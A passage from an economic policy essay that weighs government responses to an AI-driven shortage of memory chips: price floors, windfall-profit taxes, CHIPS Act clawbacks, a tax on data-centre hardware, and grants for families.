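Governments could also reduce memory makers' fear of another glut by promising to pay part of the difference whenever prices fall below an agreed floor. A company might then build earlier, and in return it would have to open the plant by a fixed date and offer some of its output to smaller buyers. If the AI boom ends, taxpayers would pay for factories that nobody needs. PJM's planned purchase of new power plants works in a similar way and has the same drawback.

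### Taxes on profits and AI hardware

A tax on windfall profits would not make memory cheaper, but it could pay for help for people who need a computer. In a similar measure in 2022, the European Union required member states to take at least 33% of any profits that oil, gas, coal and refining companies made more than 20% above their recent average. South Korea is in the best position to tax windfall profits from memory. The United States can tax Micron, but it has little claim on what Samsung and SK Hynix earn from factories in Korea.

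Hardware makers are using their profits to build the factories that should end the shortage, so taxing those profits could prolong it unless the tax exempted money spent on new capacity. The tax would also have to take account of losses, because a company that pays extra tax in good years and gets nothing back in bad ones has less reason to build.

The CHIPS Act programme already has a milder version. Under the Commerce Department's original terms, companies with large awards had to return part of any cash flow well above their forecasts, up to 75% of the award. Micron could owe at most about $4.5 billion on its $6 billion award if its contract includes that clause.

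A tax on data centres' hardware purchases would lower the price for everyone else. Suppose the total supply of memory is fixed and data centres buy half of it. Suppose also that for every 10% increase in price, data centres cut their purchases by 1% and other buyers cut theirs by 2%. A tax of one-third on data centres' purchases would then lower the makers' price by about 10%, and other buyers would get 2% more memory. Data centres would pay 20% more, including the tax, and get 2% less.

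The tax would have to be worldwide to do this. If only the United States imposed it, some data centres would move abroad, and those already abroad would buy the memory that American ones gave up. Even a worldwide tax would mainly transfer money away from memory makers and AI companies.

There is a better argument for ending the sales-tax exemptions that many American states give data centres. Families pay the tax on laptops, so the exemptions favour data centres over other buyers competing for the same scarce chips. Ending them would correct a distortion that the states created, although a 6% tax would have little effect on the world price of memory.

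### How strong is the case for intervention?

Each of the three large memory makers may gain by holding back output, and new factories can't relieve a shortage quickly. Memory also goes into cars, medical devices and network equipment, which people can't easily do without, and DRAM can make up as much as 30% of the cost of the parts in a phone or laptop. Greenwald and Stiglitz's theorem is another reason not to assume that the market outcome is the best possible.

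The memory makers reply that government action could "distort" the market and make the shortage worse. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the price-cap example suggests they are right about caps. High prices fund new factories and lead people to keep their old laptops for another year. Most families can postpone buying a computer much more easily than they can stop using electricity. A single government also controls only a small part of the world market, so most of its actions will move chips between buyers instead of increasing supply.

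The case for a general cap on memory prices is therefore weak. An official inquiry and a small reserve of memory for medical and emergency equipment are easier to justify. For families and schools that can't afford a computer, a grant would be more useful than a cap, because it would go only to those who need help and wouldn't weaken manufacturers' incentive to expand production.
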